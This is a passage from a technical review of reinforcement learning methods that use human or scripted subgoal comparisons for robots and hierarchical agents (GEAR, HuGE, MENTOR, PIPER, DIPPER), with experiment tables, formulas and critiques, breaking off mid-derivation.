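In results averaged over four runs, GEAR learned all four tasks. It was compared with HuGE, hindsight relabelling alone, VICE, the reward model of Christiano and colleagues, and a method with a hand-designed reward for each direction. According to the project page for *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, these alternatives could not solve most of the environments, and some never succeeded. A neural density model did as well as the table of counts. The table was impractical for the microwave task because the task's states were too varied.

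HuGE is the most useful comparison because it learns from the same kind of labels and trains its policy in the same way. On the pusher task, GEAR reached a much larger share of its subgoals than HuGE, although GEAR allowed only five steps for each and HuGE allowed a whole attempt. GEAR still evidently missed at least three quarters of its subgoals, since the graph's scale stops at 25%, but a miss matters less when the agent picks a new subgoal five steps later.

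This share is weak evidence of progress by itself, since an agent could reach every subgoal by choosing places next to its current position. The success rates are better evidence, but they don't isolate the filter's effect, because GEAR also chose subgoals much more often than HuGE, and the test with 20-step intervals suggests that this helps. Testing HuGE with a new subgoal every five steps and no filter would have separated the two effects.

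### Labels from a script, a crowd and experts

Balsells and colleagues also trained GEAR in the four rooms with labels from four groups of people, in runs of about four hours:

| Source | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| One person with no technical background | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the method | 1 | 341 |
| Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid crowdsourcing site | 66 | 445 |
| Volunteers, mostly in computer science and robotics | 29 | 752 |

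The agent learned the task with labels from every source, including a program, and the non-experts' labels did not noticeably harm learning. The groups gave different numbers of labels, so the experiment can't be used to rank them. Wrong labels also do little harm in this maze, as the tests of HuGE showed.

In the crowd experiment, each worker received $0.50 for answering 12 questions, which took about two minutes. Four of the questions had known answers, and the researchers discarded the work of 12 of the 78 participants for failing to meet their requirements. The 66 accepted sets cost $33, or about 7 cents per usable label. The check allowed one wrong answer and one "I don't know", so somebody who guessed all four answers would have passed about 31% of the time. It would catch most people who had misunderstood the question, but not all careless ones.

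To test the effect of the number of labels, the researchers had a program supply comparisons on the pusher task every 1, 5 or 50 episodes. As with HuGE, asking less often saved labels but took more steps. The graph of these runs extends to 140,000 labels, which a program can easily supply but which is about 300 times the number the crowd gave in the maze.

None of these experiments tested the filter without the human comparisons. An agent that chose subgoals at random from the reachable states would have shown how much the comparisons contributed once the filter had removed unreachable subgoals.

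### Two real robots

In the first real-world test, a TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot) learned to travel between opposite corners of a furnished room. Over eight hours, 40 crowd workers supplied 453 labels. In the second, a Franka robot arm learned to push an object between two corners of an arena, and 22 workers supplied 200 labels in one hour. Both robots started with about ten trajectories that a person had recorded by remote control, and both improved with practice.

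The labels seem to have played different roles in the two tests, because the robots received them at very different rates. The published curves cover about 1,200 episodes for the TurtleBot and about 30 for the arm, which works out to one label for every two or three episodes for the TurtleBot and nearly seven labels per episode for the arm. The arm had ten recorded trajectories and made only about 30 attempts, so much of its skill may have come from the recordings. Neither robot had a control run with the same recordings and no labels.

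The label counts leave out other kinds of help. Someone nudged the pushed object out of a corner about once every half hour. A camera above the room tracked coloured markers on the TurtleBot, and its depth sensor prevented collisions. Such help is common in the field. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that robots with fewer manual resets may still depend on prepared workspaces, backup controllers or expert corrections, and recommends that evaluations record them.

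### Where density misleads

Balsells and colleagues note that exploration on real hardware can be unsafe, that recording trajectories takes effort, and that the method needs a compact description of the state instead of raw images. They also warn that density is a valid substitute for reachability only in "a small set of quasistatic systems", meaning those that move slowly and stay put when the robot stops. A block on a table stays in place while the arm corrects a small mistake, but a walking robot that makes the same mistake may fall over, even if it has recorded many successful runs.

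Density has another weakness, even on a quiet tabletop, because it counts arrivals but not attempts. Suppose that, from its current state, the agent has reached one state in 6 of 500 attempts and another in all 4 attempts. With a threshold of 5, the filter accepts the first state and rejects the second. The original dynamical distance had a similar flaw.

The density of a pair also depends on how often the agent has visited its current state. In a rarely visited corner, all pairs are rare, so the filter rejects them all and the robot moves at random, even if one easy push would free it. Dividing by the number of visits would remove this effect, but then a journey that succeeded by luck from a state visited only once would look certain to succeed again.

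Finally, the filter tests whether the agent can reach a subgoal, but not whether it can get back. GEAR does not discourage the arm from pushing an object into a corner, so a person still had to intervene occasionally.

### Later tests of what a robot can do next

A learned score can account for failures. *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to estimate $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps the current policy needs to reach its goal. Attempts that never reach the goal count as zero. With the paper's usual $\gamma$ of 0.99, a goal that the policy always reaches in 20 steps should score 0.82, and one that it reaches in 20 steps only half the time should score 0.41. In the example above, the state reached 6 times in 500 would score below 0.012.

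Patil and colleagues used this score for almost the opposite purpose. Their agent also alternates between the goal and the starting position, but it tends to turn round early when the score is high, since a high score suggests it has little left to learn there. It matched or beat earlier reset-free methods on three of four simulated robot tasks. The score could replace density in GEAR's filter only if the agent could recognise success at any candidate state, but theirs can recognise it only at its final goals and starting positions. They warn that the method may be poorly suited to environments with irreversible states because it explores more aggressively.

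Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, trained an agent to return to a starting position without any human labels or demonstrations. The agent learns a simulator of its surroundings and trains its policy inside it, using the dynamical distance of Hartikainen and colleagues as the reward. An agent that explored wherever its simulator was poor wandered over the whole arena. They therefore had the agent travel to a final goal and then to a starting position in 20% of exploration rounds, and drew 20% of the training goals from these states.

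Adding the test helped most on the three hardest of eight simulated tasks, with gains of 45% and 13% on two block-moving tasks and 36% on a walking four-legged robot, which is not a quasistatic system. The agent also learned to pick blocks out of corners. On a door-closing task, however, the method did worse than simpler ones, apparently because the door's movement was hard to model. Yang and colleagues did not test the method on images or a real robot. Their agent had information about where it had to start and finish, which was enough to guide it on these tasks without human comparisons.

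The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) says that after an attempt, a real robot can continue by either restoring the scene or choosing a next task that the scene allows. *ENPIRE* (2026) restores the scene and has AI coding agents write the reset routine, such as one that pulls a graphics card back out of its slot.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, took the second. A vision-language model uses an image of the table to identify which of eight tasks are possible, serving the same purpose as GEAR's density filter. The robot then favours the possible tasks it often fails. If two tasks are possible and their recent success rates are 90% and 50%, it picks the harder one 83% of the time. Starting from a pretrained robot model and 400 demonstrations, the robot improved its average success rate from 55% to 71.9%.

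The model correctly identified possible tasks in 96 of 100 test scenes, but the robot still got stuck and needed human help 30 times in one six-hour run of 456 episodes, mostly after dropping an object in an awkward position. The tasks also came in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so completing one set up the other. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no such reverse task.

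A possible task can still be a poor use of time. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, had a small robot arm move a cube into a tray and back, always attempting whichever task the cube's position allowed. In three sessions of about ten minutes, 79% of attempts succeeded, but failures took up 27% of the time the arm was working. Asking a person for help after two failures in a row did not reduce that share in two further sessions. Most of the extra human time in those sessions was spent on cubes the arm had knocked out of reach.

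## Two-level agents: comparisons give direction, a distance limit sets difficulty (2018 to 2024)

HuGE and GEAR choose subgoals from states the agent has already visited, but the high-level policy of a two-level agent can propose any point in the goal space, including points the agent can't reach. A person comparing two proposals can usually see which one is closer to the final goal, but not whether the low-level policy can reach it yet. MENTOR, the most developed two-level method, therefore uses human comparisons for direction and a learned distance to limit how far the agent tries to go at once. Two earlier methods also applied comparisons at the high level, but without a distance limit.

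### Grasping with simulated preferences

In *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2018), Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up objects. The high-level policy chose a type of grasp (pinch, power or medium wrap) and a place to hold the object. Each grasp type had its own low-level policy, which then set the ten numbers that define the hand's movement.

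Despite the title, a program produced all the preferences. It scored two successive attempts with a known reward, added random noise to each score and chose the attempt with the higher noisy score. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so the program ranked two attempts correctly about 76% of the time when their true rewards differed by 1.

The method uses two reward models. The outcome model learns from the preferences and receives only three numbers describing the result, such as how far the object moved and how much it turned. The movement model predicts the outcome model's score from the planned movement, before the robot carries it out. The preferences therefore only have to train a model with three inputs, while every attempt helps train the movement model, whether or not anyone judged it. The agent requests a comparison only if it expects the answer to change the outcome model by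 more than a set threshold.

In a simpler task, the agent had to throw a ball at a target with one of two arms, on the left or right of a hilly landscape. After 500 throws, it chose the better-placed arm 97% of the time with the outcome model and 75% of the time without it, when the preferences had to train the movement model directly.

Pinsler and colleagues also varied the threshold for requesting a comparison. Over 200 throws, a low threshold led to about 60 requests and a high one to about 10. With about 10 comparisons, the agent learned which of the two arms to use at least as quickly as with 60, but its throws ended up less precise, with an average reward of 1.85 instead of about 2.05.

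On the grasping task, the robot started with 12 demonstrations of each grasp type. Its success rate rose from 58% to 89% after 250 attempts, averaged over three runs. This gain came from the low-level policies. The high-level policy was already nearly optimal at choosing the grasp type because of a shape-matching procedure. Its choices got worse while the reward models were learning and recovered only by the end. The experiment is good evidence that preferences can improve how a robot carries out a grasp, but not that they help it choose one.

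### People comparing subgoals in video games

Bougie and Ichise (2021), in *Hierarchical learning from human preferences and curiosity*, asked real people to compare subgoals. The person sees an image of the current state and images of two possible subgoals. They pick the better one, call them equal or say that they cannot compare them. A Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into a score $\hat r(s,g)$ for choosing subgoal $g$ in state $s$, and the high-level policy receives

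$$r=0.7\,R_{\text{task}}+0.3\,\hat r(s,g),$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward that the environment pays after the choice. Keeping the task's own reward lets the agent correct some human mistakes through experience.

Each subgoal has its own low-level policy, which receives a reward of 1 for reaching the subgoal, −1 for failing, and a curiosity bonus for entering unfamiliar states. To detect these states, one network is trained to predict the output of another, whose random weights stay fixed. The prediction error is large for states the first network has rarely seen, so it indicates how new a state is.

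The agent also uses curiosity to choose its subgoals. It searches for regularly visited states whose novelty scores are much lower under the current predictor than under older copies, and keeps those that look different enough from its existing subgoals. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps and locked doors, the subgoals included picking up the key.

To save labels, the system requests a human comparison only when its score for a subgoal is uncertain. It calculates the score 500 times, each time with different parts of the network switched off at random, and requests a comparison when the results vary too much. It shows the high-level policy's second choice as the alternative.

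Three friends and colleagues of the researchers supplied the answers, after trying each task for an hour. They took 1.6 seconds per answer on average, compared with three to five seconds for the video clips used by Christiano and colleagues. Each Atari game was limited to 3,000 answers, or about 80 minutes of work, and doubling that limit made little difference. A simulated arm needed 156 answers on average to learn to pick up and place an object.

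The table gives final scores on three games and the success rate on that pick-and-place task, with averages over ten runs:

| Condition | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Pitfall | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 19,914 | 68,874 | 1,288 | 97% |
| 5% wrong answers | 18,657 | 66,145 | 992 | 94% |
| 10% wrong answers | 16,569 | 63,693 | 759 | 79% |
| 20% wrong answers | 15,028 | 58,304 | 704 | 76% |
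| Person who knew only the controls | 16,125 | 57,090 | 1,022 | not tested |
| Learned judge, no person | 13,125 | 46,601 | 611 | not tested |
| Randomly chosen subgoals | 12,698 | 49,217 | 576 | 39% |

Bougie and Ichise describe the method as reasonably robust to wrong answers. That is fair for Private Eye, but in Pitfall 20% wrong answers cut the score by 45%. More surprisingly, with randomly chosen subgoals (last row) the agent did about as badly as without a person, and on the robot task it did far worse than with 20% wrong answers. A person can only choose among the options on the screen, so comparisons help little if none of the options is useful.

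The learned judge was a network that predicted the game score following each subgoal. On three other games (Gravitar, Seaquest and Solaris), it came within 17% of the human result, so people were not needed for much of the benefit there. Bougie and Ichise attribute its weaker results on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall to the length of those games, which makes future scores hard to predict.

This agent receives the game's score as well as the human answers, so comparisons with other methods need some care. On Montezuma's Revenge it reached 19,914, while an agent that used the same kind of curiosity without hierarchy or labels reached 8,152. The clip-comparison method scored only 23, but there the learned reward replaces the game's score. On Gravitar, the curious agent without labels scored higher, with 3,906 against 3,100. Subgoal comparisons needed about half as many labels as clip comparisons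 in the paper's own measurements, so its claim that they need fewer by several orders of magnitude is much too strong.

The high-level policy receives its human bonus for proposing a subgoal, even if the low-level policy then fails to reach it. Early in training, the subgoal people like best may be one the agent cannot reach. The task reward eventually discourages such proposals, but this can take a long time when rewards are sparse.

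### How MENTOR combines a score and a distance

*MENTOR*, by Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, adds an explicit limit on difficulty. Training repeats these steps:

1. The high-level policy receives the current state and the final goal, and proposes a subgoal.
2. A low-level policy tries to reach it. On success the high-level policy proposes another, until the episode ends.
3. At set intervals, a person compares pairs of recent proposals and picks the one more useful for reaching the goal. These answers train a reward model.
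4. A distance model learns from recent trajectories how many steps lie between states.
5. The high-level policy trains to earn a high score from the reward model while keeping its subgoals within a distance $k$.
6. The low-level policy trains with hindsight relabelling.
7. The agent tests the low-level policy on proposed subgoals and adjusts $k$ according to how often it succeeds.

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as in the earlier methods. Each item in a comparison is a state and the subgoal proposed there, and the two states can differ. If the person has no preference, the label is 0.5.

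The distance model starts from the regression of Hartikainen and colleagues on the recorded number of steps, and adds a term for failures. For a trajectory of length $L$ that pursued the subgoal $g_{\text{sub}}$, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(d(s_i,s_j)-(j-i)\big)^2+\mathbf 1[\text{missed}]\,\big(d(s_i,g_{\text{sub}})-L\big)^2\Big].$$

The factor $\mathbf 1[\text{missed}]$ is 1 if the trajectory did not end at its subgoal and 0 otherwise. A missed subgoal therefore counts as being a full trajectory away, whereas the 2019 distance ignored failed attempts.

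Suppose a subgoal takes 20 steps when the agent succeeds, and a failed attempt lasts 100. If successes and failures carry equal weight, the learned distance is 20 when the agent always succeeds, 60 when it succeeds half the time and 92 when it succeeds one time in ten. The distance therefore measures reliability as well as travel time. However, a subgoal 120 steps away gets the same distance as one walled off from the agent, because both count as 100.

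With the reward model's score $r$ and a weight $\alpha$, the high-level policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,g_{\text{sub}},g)-\alpha\max\big(d(s,g_{\text{sub}})-k,\,0\big)\big].$$

A subgoal within the distance limit receives no penalty, and beyond the limit the penalty grows with the excess distance. A very good subgoal slightly beyond the limit can therefore still be chosen, whereas GEAR's filter discards any subgoal that fails its test.

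Two printed formulas need correcting before anyone implements them. The constraint measures distance from the subgoal to the final goal, which would penalise the subgoals furthest from the goal, but the surrounding text describes a limit on distance from the current state. The training formula also reverses the labels, treating 0 as a preference for the second item when it is defined as a preference for the first.

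### A limit that moves with the agent's skill

Suppose the high-level policy is choosing between two subgoals. The reward model gives A a score of 0.9 because it is close to the final goal, but it is 0.8 away from the agent. B scores only 0.4 and is 0.25 away. With $\alpha=2$, the totals are:

| Limit $k$ | Subgoal A | Subgoal B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.4 | B |
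| 0.7 | 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.4 | A |

The person's preference for A is the same in both rows. The agent practises on B while the limit is tight and switches to A once $k$ passes 0.55. The distance limit therefore acts as a curriculum, a sequence of tasks from easy to hard, and nobody has to label how hard each subgoal is.

The limit $k$ starts at 0.05. It rises by 0.05 if the low-level policy reaches at least 60% of its test subgoals and falls by 0.05 if the policy reaches fewer than 30%. Otherwise it stays the same. These values imply that the distances are rescaled, perhaps to fractions of an episode. In that case, the first limit in a 100-step episode would be five steps, and the limit would need at least 19 increases to reach the full 100 steps.

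The weight $\alpha$ is hard to set by hand. In the example, a weight of 0.5 is too small to change the outcome, so A wins at every value of $k$. With a weight of 20, A wins only when $k$ is above 0.775. A weight that large also makes the agent very sensitive to the limit, because moving $k$ by 0.05 can change a subgoal's total by 1, the entire range of the reward model's score.

Zhou and colleagues therefore let the weight adjust itself:

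$$\alpha\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \alpha+\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\,d(s,g_{\text{sub}})-k\,]\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. If the agent keeps proposing A when $k$ is 0.3, the average excess is 0.5 and the weight rises quickly. If it keeps proposing B, the excess is −0.05 and the weight falls a tenth as fast. The update omits the maximum used in the penalty so that the weight can fall, but this means it controls only the average distance. With the limit at 0.3, a batch with half its subgoals at distance 0.1 and half at 0.5 leaves the weight unchanged, although half of the subgoals exceed the limit.

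On the pick-and-place task, fixed weights of 0.5 and 5 made learning slow. A weight of 20 made it faster but unstable, and sensitive to the size of the changes in $k$. With the self-adjusting weight, the agent learned quickly without careful tuning of those changes.

The test of skill is weak because it uses whatever subgoals the high-level policy proposes. If these are all much nearer than the limit, the agent's successes keep raising $k$ even though it has never tried a subgoal at that distance. Zhou and colleagues report a related problem: after $k$ had increased many times, the high-level policy sometimes stopped trying new subgoals.

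### Other ways to limit a subgoal

Zhang and colleagues (2020) set the distance limit as a fixed number of steps. Their journal version, *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021), tests the limit with a four-legged robot in a maze. The policy with the limit proposed far fewer unreachable subgoals, such as points inside walls, than HIRO, which has no limit.

Zhang and colleagues had also compared two ways to enforce the limit. One gave the high-level policy a negative reward for each subgoal that was too far away. The other trained the policy directly through the network that predicted adjacency, so the training signal indicated which way to move the subgoal as well as that it was too far. The direct method worked better. MENTOR is closer to the weaker method because it puts its penalty into the reward, but the penalty grows with distance and so gives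 more guidance than a flat one. MENTOR was not compared with Zhang and colleagues' method.

Whether the agent has reached a subgoal also depends on how close it has to get. Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2024), in *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, warn against fixing this distance in advance. If the distance is too small, the low-level policy may never reach any subgoal and so have little to learn from. In MENTOR, the curriculum would also stay at its first stage, because $k$ rises only after successes.

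Later methods use similar limits without human comparisons. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) adds a distance term with a fixed weight to the high-level reward, to discourage subgoals that are too hard to reach. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a self-adjusting weight to limit the expected safety cost of a subgoal. Checking only that the subgoal itself was in a safe place led the high-level policy to propose safe points behind obstacles, which the low-level policy could not reach.

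### Keeping both levels exploring

MENTOR has three supporting parts that deal with exploration and with changes in the agent during training. The first takes the proposals for people to compare from recent episodes only, to avoid using labels on subgoals the agent has already mastered. Without this restriction, the reward model was fitted to the whole maze at once and learned more slowly.

The upper-level policy receives a small reward for varying its choices (an entropy bonus), which helps it avoid settling on one subgoal too early. This worked better than the novelty bonus that Bougie and Ichise had used at the lower level. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing distance limit, $k$. A distant subgoal may be a bad choice early in training and a good one after $k$ has grown. By then the agent has already tried that subgoal, so a novelty bonus no longer encourages the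 agent to choose it, but an entropy bonus does.

At the lower level, the agent has two policies that share one memory. The exploring policy collects the data and receives a reward for reaching subgoals plus a novelty bonus. The base policy learns from the same data with only the subgoal reward, so it benefits from the exploration without being trained to seek novelty.

In the final tests, the base policy pursues the goal without subgoals, so human labels affect only what the agent practises, as in HuGE. Errors in the reward model can still harm final performance, although Zhou and colleagues conclude otherwise, because a high-level policy that keeps setting subgoals in the wrong direction can leave the base policy with no experience near the goal. The base policy learns with a critic, a network that estimates future reward, rather than by imitating its own trajectories as HuGE does. It should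 therefore be less prone to copying habits acquired on the way to other goals.

People also have no way to influence how the lower level behaves between subgoals. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) addresses this by turning specifications written in ordinary language into separate rewards for the two levels.

### Six simulated tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested MENTOR on the four rooms and on five tasks with a simulated robot arm: pushing a block, picking up and placing a block, moving a drawer, pushing a block past an obstacle, and pushing a puck around several obstacles. Scripted labels replaced human ones in the main comparison. Each result came from five runs, with 50 test attempts per evaluation.

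MENTOR learned faster and more consistently than the alternatives. PEBBLE, a later version of learning from clip comparisons, and the distance method of Hartikainen and colleagues rarely learned these tasks. Zhou and colleagues reimplemented the method of Bougie and Ichise with hindsight relabelling. It did worse than hindsight relabelling alone on the block-pushing task and was not clearly better on the four-rooms or puck tasks. The change of setting may have hurt its results, since it was designed to choose from a list of discovered subgoals.

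These comparisons cannot show which part of MENTOR was responsible, so Zhou and colleagues removed parts on the pushing and pick-and-place tasks:

| Part removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | Slower, less stable learning and lower success |
| Distance limit | Slower, less stable learning and lower success |
| Separate exploring and base policies | Lower success, even at the end of training |

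With the distance limit, the agent mastered nearby subgoals before moving on to slightly harder ones, whereas without it the difficulty of the subgoals varied at random.

The four-rooms task shows most clearly why the comparisons need a distance limit. With both the comparisons and the limit, the subgoals moved through the rooms in the correct order. When Zhou and colleagues removed the limit, the high-level policy soon learned to propose points near the goal. These proposals matched the labels, but the low-level policy was still in the start room and could not reach them.

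### How much the labels saved

In another four rooms experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied how often the script answered questions and how many it answered each time. Without labels, the agent needed 3,522 episodes on average to reach 100% success. The table shows how many it needed with labels. In brackets is the total number of labels, calculated from these averages and rounded to the nearest ten.

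| Labels per round | Every 25 episodes | Every 50 episodes | Every 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,565 (630) | 1,765 (350) | 1,820 (180) |
| 25 | 1,455 (1,460) | 1,770 (890) | 1,683 (420) |
| 50 | 1,406 (2,810) | 1,735 (1,740) | 1,760 (880) |

The smallest number of labels, about 180, brought most of the benefit, saving 1,702 episodes, or roughly nine per label. Increasing the number to about 2,810 saved another 414 episodes, so each further episode saved took more than six additional labels.

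Labels also worked better when they were collected more often. With a round every 25 episodes, 630 labels led to faster learning than 1,740 labels with a round every 50. The tests of HuGE showed a similar pattern. Collecting more labels per round had no consistent effect at the two longer intervals, where the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The agent still solved the maze without labels, using only hindsight relabelling, curiosity and the other parts of the method. In this maze, labels roughly halved the training time, which varied much more from run to run without them.

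### One run with human labels per task

People supplied labels for two tasks, the four-rooms maze and block pushing. In the maze, annotators saw the proposals as coloured circles and pressed 0 or 1 to pick the better one, or 2 if they could not decide. They answered 10 questions every 25 episodes. If the agent learned as fast as with scripted labels, they would give about 630 answers, close to the 660 that two people gave HuGE in its version of the maze. For block pushing, the text gives 50 labels every 50 episodes, but a figure caption gives 10 every 25.

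The human answers differed from the script's 10% to 20% of the time, so even a model that reproduced the script perfectly would match only 80% to 90% of the human answers. The reward model matched about 75% of its training labels in the maze and 80% in block pushing.

Agents trained on human labels learned about as fast as those trained on scripted labels, and clearly faster than those without labels. Zhou and colleagues conclude that scripted labels could replace human ones in their other experiments. However, the human result for each task comes from a single run, while the other conditions have five runs each. The runs without labels varied widely, so one good run with human labels is encouraging but weak evidence of average performance. The other four tasks had no human labels.

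### What the scripted judge knows

For the five robot-arm tasks, the script labels as better whichever subgoal is closer to the final goal in a straight line. The agent already receives the goal's position, so the only information these labels add is that closer is better. A designer could write that rule as a one-line reward for the high-level policy, without any comparisons, but the paper does not report a run with this reward. The rule also doesn't account for the obstacles in two of the tasks, where a person's knowledge would be most useful.

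A straight-line rule can still be useful at the upper level, although it failed as a reward for a robot's actions in experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues. MENTOR uses it only to rank proposed subgoals. The low-level policy keeps its sparse reward, so the arm isn't penalized for a clumsy push.

In the four rooms, the script knows much more. The start is at (0.4, −0.4) and the goal is at (0.25, 0.25). The script scores a position $s$ as follows:

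| Room | Score |
|---|---|
| Bottom right (start) | $-\lVert s-(0,-0.3)\rVert-1$ |
| Bottom left | $-\lVert s-(-0.3,0)\rVert-0.6$ |
| Top left | $-\lVert s-(0,0.3)\rVert-0.3$ |
| Top right (goal) | $-\lVert s-(0.25,0.25)\rVert$ |

The points in the first three rows lie on the boundaries between rooms and mark the way into the next one. The constants put the rooms in the right order. Together they amount to a list of subgoals, which is exactly what a method for finding subgoals is supposed to make unnecessary. The difference from a straight-line rule is large:

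| Position | Script's score | Straight line to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.41 | 0.67 |
| Start room, by the wall below the goal (0.25, −0.05) | −1.35 | 0.30 |
| Start room, at the exit (0.01, −0.3) | −1.01 | 0.60 |
| Bottom left room, at the exit (−0.3, −0.01) | −0.61 | 0.61 |
| Top left room, just inside (−0.3, 0.01) | −0.72 | 0.60 |
| Top left room, at the exit (−0.01, 0.3) | −0.31 | 0.26 |
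| Goal | 0 | 0 |

A judge that used straight-line distance would send the agent to the wall below the goal, while this script sends it to the exit. The result with 180 labels therefore measures how quickly a network can learn a route that its designers had already written down. A person with a floor plan would also know the route, so the script is a reasonable substitute for a person in this maze. The result is less informative about tasks where the person has only a rough idea of the way.

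The script also makes a mistake that a person probably wouldn't. When the agent moves from the bottom left room into the top left one, its score drops from −0.61 to −0.72, and it must cover about a quarter of the distance to the next exit before its score exceeds the one at the doorway it just left. Someone who preferred the position inside the new room would count as disagreeing with the script, so some of the 10% to 20% disagreement may come from cases where the person was right.

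When a formula supplies the comparisons, training no longer requires a person, only the knowledge used to write the formula. *PIPER* (2024) removes the need for such a formula too, by deriving the preferences from the task's sparse reward.

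## Subgoal preferences generated without a person (2024 to 2026)

In *PIPER*, by Singh, Suttle and colleagues, a program chooses between two sequences of subgoals using only the test for whether the agent has reached its final goal. The high-level policy learns from these choices.

Singh and colleagues generated preferences without a person mainly because human comparisons take so much time. A follow-up method, DIPPER, used about 10,000 comparisons per task (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*). In 2017, people comparing video clips took three to five seconds for each comparison. At that speed, one person would need 8 to 14 hours per task.

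They kept the comparisons because stored rewards go out of date as the low-level policy improves, whereas a judgement about two recorded sequences doesn't change.

### Turning success into comparisons

In PIPER's maze task, an attempt lasts 225 steps and the high-level policy sets a new subgoal every 15 steps, so a full attempt contains 15 subgoals. At the end of each 15-step period, the program gives a score of 0 if the agent is at the final goal and −1 if it isn't. It then adds up the scores for each sequence and labels the one with the higher total as preferred.

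Two failed attempts both score −15, which says nothing about which was better. PIPER therefore applies hindsight relabelling to the comparison itself. The program picks a state that one of the two attempts visited, treats it as the goal and scores both attempts again. Suppose attempt A got from the start room into the bottom left room of the four rooms maze, and attempt B never left the start room:

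| Goal used for scoring | Attempt A | Attempt B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real goal | −15 | −15 | Neither |
| A place that only A reached, once | −14 | −15 | A |
| A place that only B reached, once | −15 | −14 | B |

Relabelling produces plenty of clear answers, but they only record which attempt reached which place. They don't show that A made more progress towards the real goal, which a person with a floor plan would say at once. The network has to learn the direction of the real goal by generalising from one goal to another.

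The rest of the method is standard. A reward model learns from the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, and its scores replace the old rewards in the high-level policy's memory. The policy uses a delayed copy of the reward model to keep training stable.

This method replaces only the stored rewards. The memory also records where the agent ended up after each subgoal, and those outcomes still come from older versions of the low-level policy. Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the method removes the instability caused by a changing low-level policy is therefore too strong.

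The comparisons can become outdated too. Early in training, the high-level policy may correctly propose the left doorway, but the attempt fails because the arm can't get there. The program then prefers another attempt that succeeded. Later the arm learns to reach the doorway easily, but the stored comparison still counts against proposing it. If a person instead compares two proposed subgoals by how close they are to the goal, the answer stays correct however well the arm moves. The argument for stable preferences therefore applies better to human judgements of subgoals than to a program's judgements of outcomes.

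### A value function as a test of feasibility

A sequence can also win although the low-level policy missed every subgoal in it and reached the goal by luck. To discourage impossible subgoals, PIPER adds a second term to the score of each one:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{success}}+\alpha\,V_L(s,g)$$

Here $V_L(s,g)$ is the low-level policy's value function, which estimates the total reward the policy will collect while pursuing subgoal $g$ from state $s$. The policy receives −1 for every step it is away from the subgoal. Over 15 steps without discounting, the value is −5 if the policy always reaches the subgoal in five steps, −10 if it does so half the time and otherwise never reaches it, and −15 if it always fails.

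The low-level policy's value function is close to MENTOR's learned distance with the sign reversed, because both treat a failure as taking the maximum number of steps. It doesn't have to be learned separately, since the low-level policy needs one anyway. But MENTOR penalises only subgoals beyond its distance limit, while a value term penalises a subgoal for every extra step needed to reach it. If the term's weight is too large, the agent keeps choosing trivial subgoals next to its current position.

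PIPER weights the value term by 0.00001 in the maze and 0.0001 for picking up a block. Even if all 15 subgoals had a value of −100, the lowest that a discount factor of 0.99 allows, the term would change a maze attempt's total by only 0.015. Success scores differ by whole numbers, so the value term can only break ties. In those cases it fully determines the label, because a lead of 0.001 produces the same label as a lead of 10.

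The labels then depend on the current low-level policy after all, since a tie can go the other way once its value function changes.

### Training the high-level policy without a reward model

PIPER still needs a reward model and reinforcement learning to turn its scores into a policy. DIPPER avoids both by using direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique from language-model training that adjusts a policy to make preferred behaviour more likely than rejected behaviour. *Hierarchical Preference Optimization* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related method, HPO.

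Both start by writing the two levels as one optimisation problem inside another. The high-level policy $\pi_H$ should do as well as possible, given that the low-level policy $\pi_L$ responds as well as possible to its subgoals:

$$\max_{\pi_H} J(\pi_H,\pi_L^*)\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_L^*=\arg\max_{\pi_L}V_L(\pi_H)$$

DIPPER replaces the inner problem with a penalty. Let $V_L^*$ be the value that the best possible low-level policy would achieve. The shortfall $\Delta_t=V_L^*(s_t,g_t)-V_L(s_t,g_t)$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the low-level policy can't do any better on that subgoal. With a weight $\lambda$, the high-level reward becomes

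$$R_t=r_t-\lambda\Delta_t.$$

The next step uses a standard result for agents that also receive a bonus, with weight $\beta$, for keeping their choices varied. For the best such policy, the log-probability of a subgoal equals its advantage over the average choice, divided by $\beta$. If $V_H(s)$ is the high-level value of a state, this gives

$$\beta\log\pi_H(g_t\mid s_t)=R_t+V_H(s_{t+1})-V_H(s_t).$$

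Adding this up over a whole sequence cancels all the intermediate values, just as in potential-based shaping, and only the value of the first state remains:

$$\sum_t r_t=V_H(s_0)+\sum_t\bigl[\beta\log\pi_H(g_t\mid s_t)+\lambda\Delta_t\bigr]$$

The total reward of a sequence is now written in terms of the policy itself. Call the last sum $S(\tau)$. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two totals matters, so $V_H(s_0)$ drops out if both sequences start from the same state with the same goal. The loss for a preferred sequence $\tau^+$ and a rejected one $\tau^-$ is then

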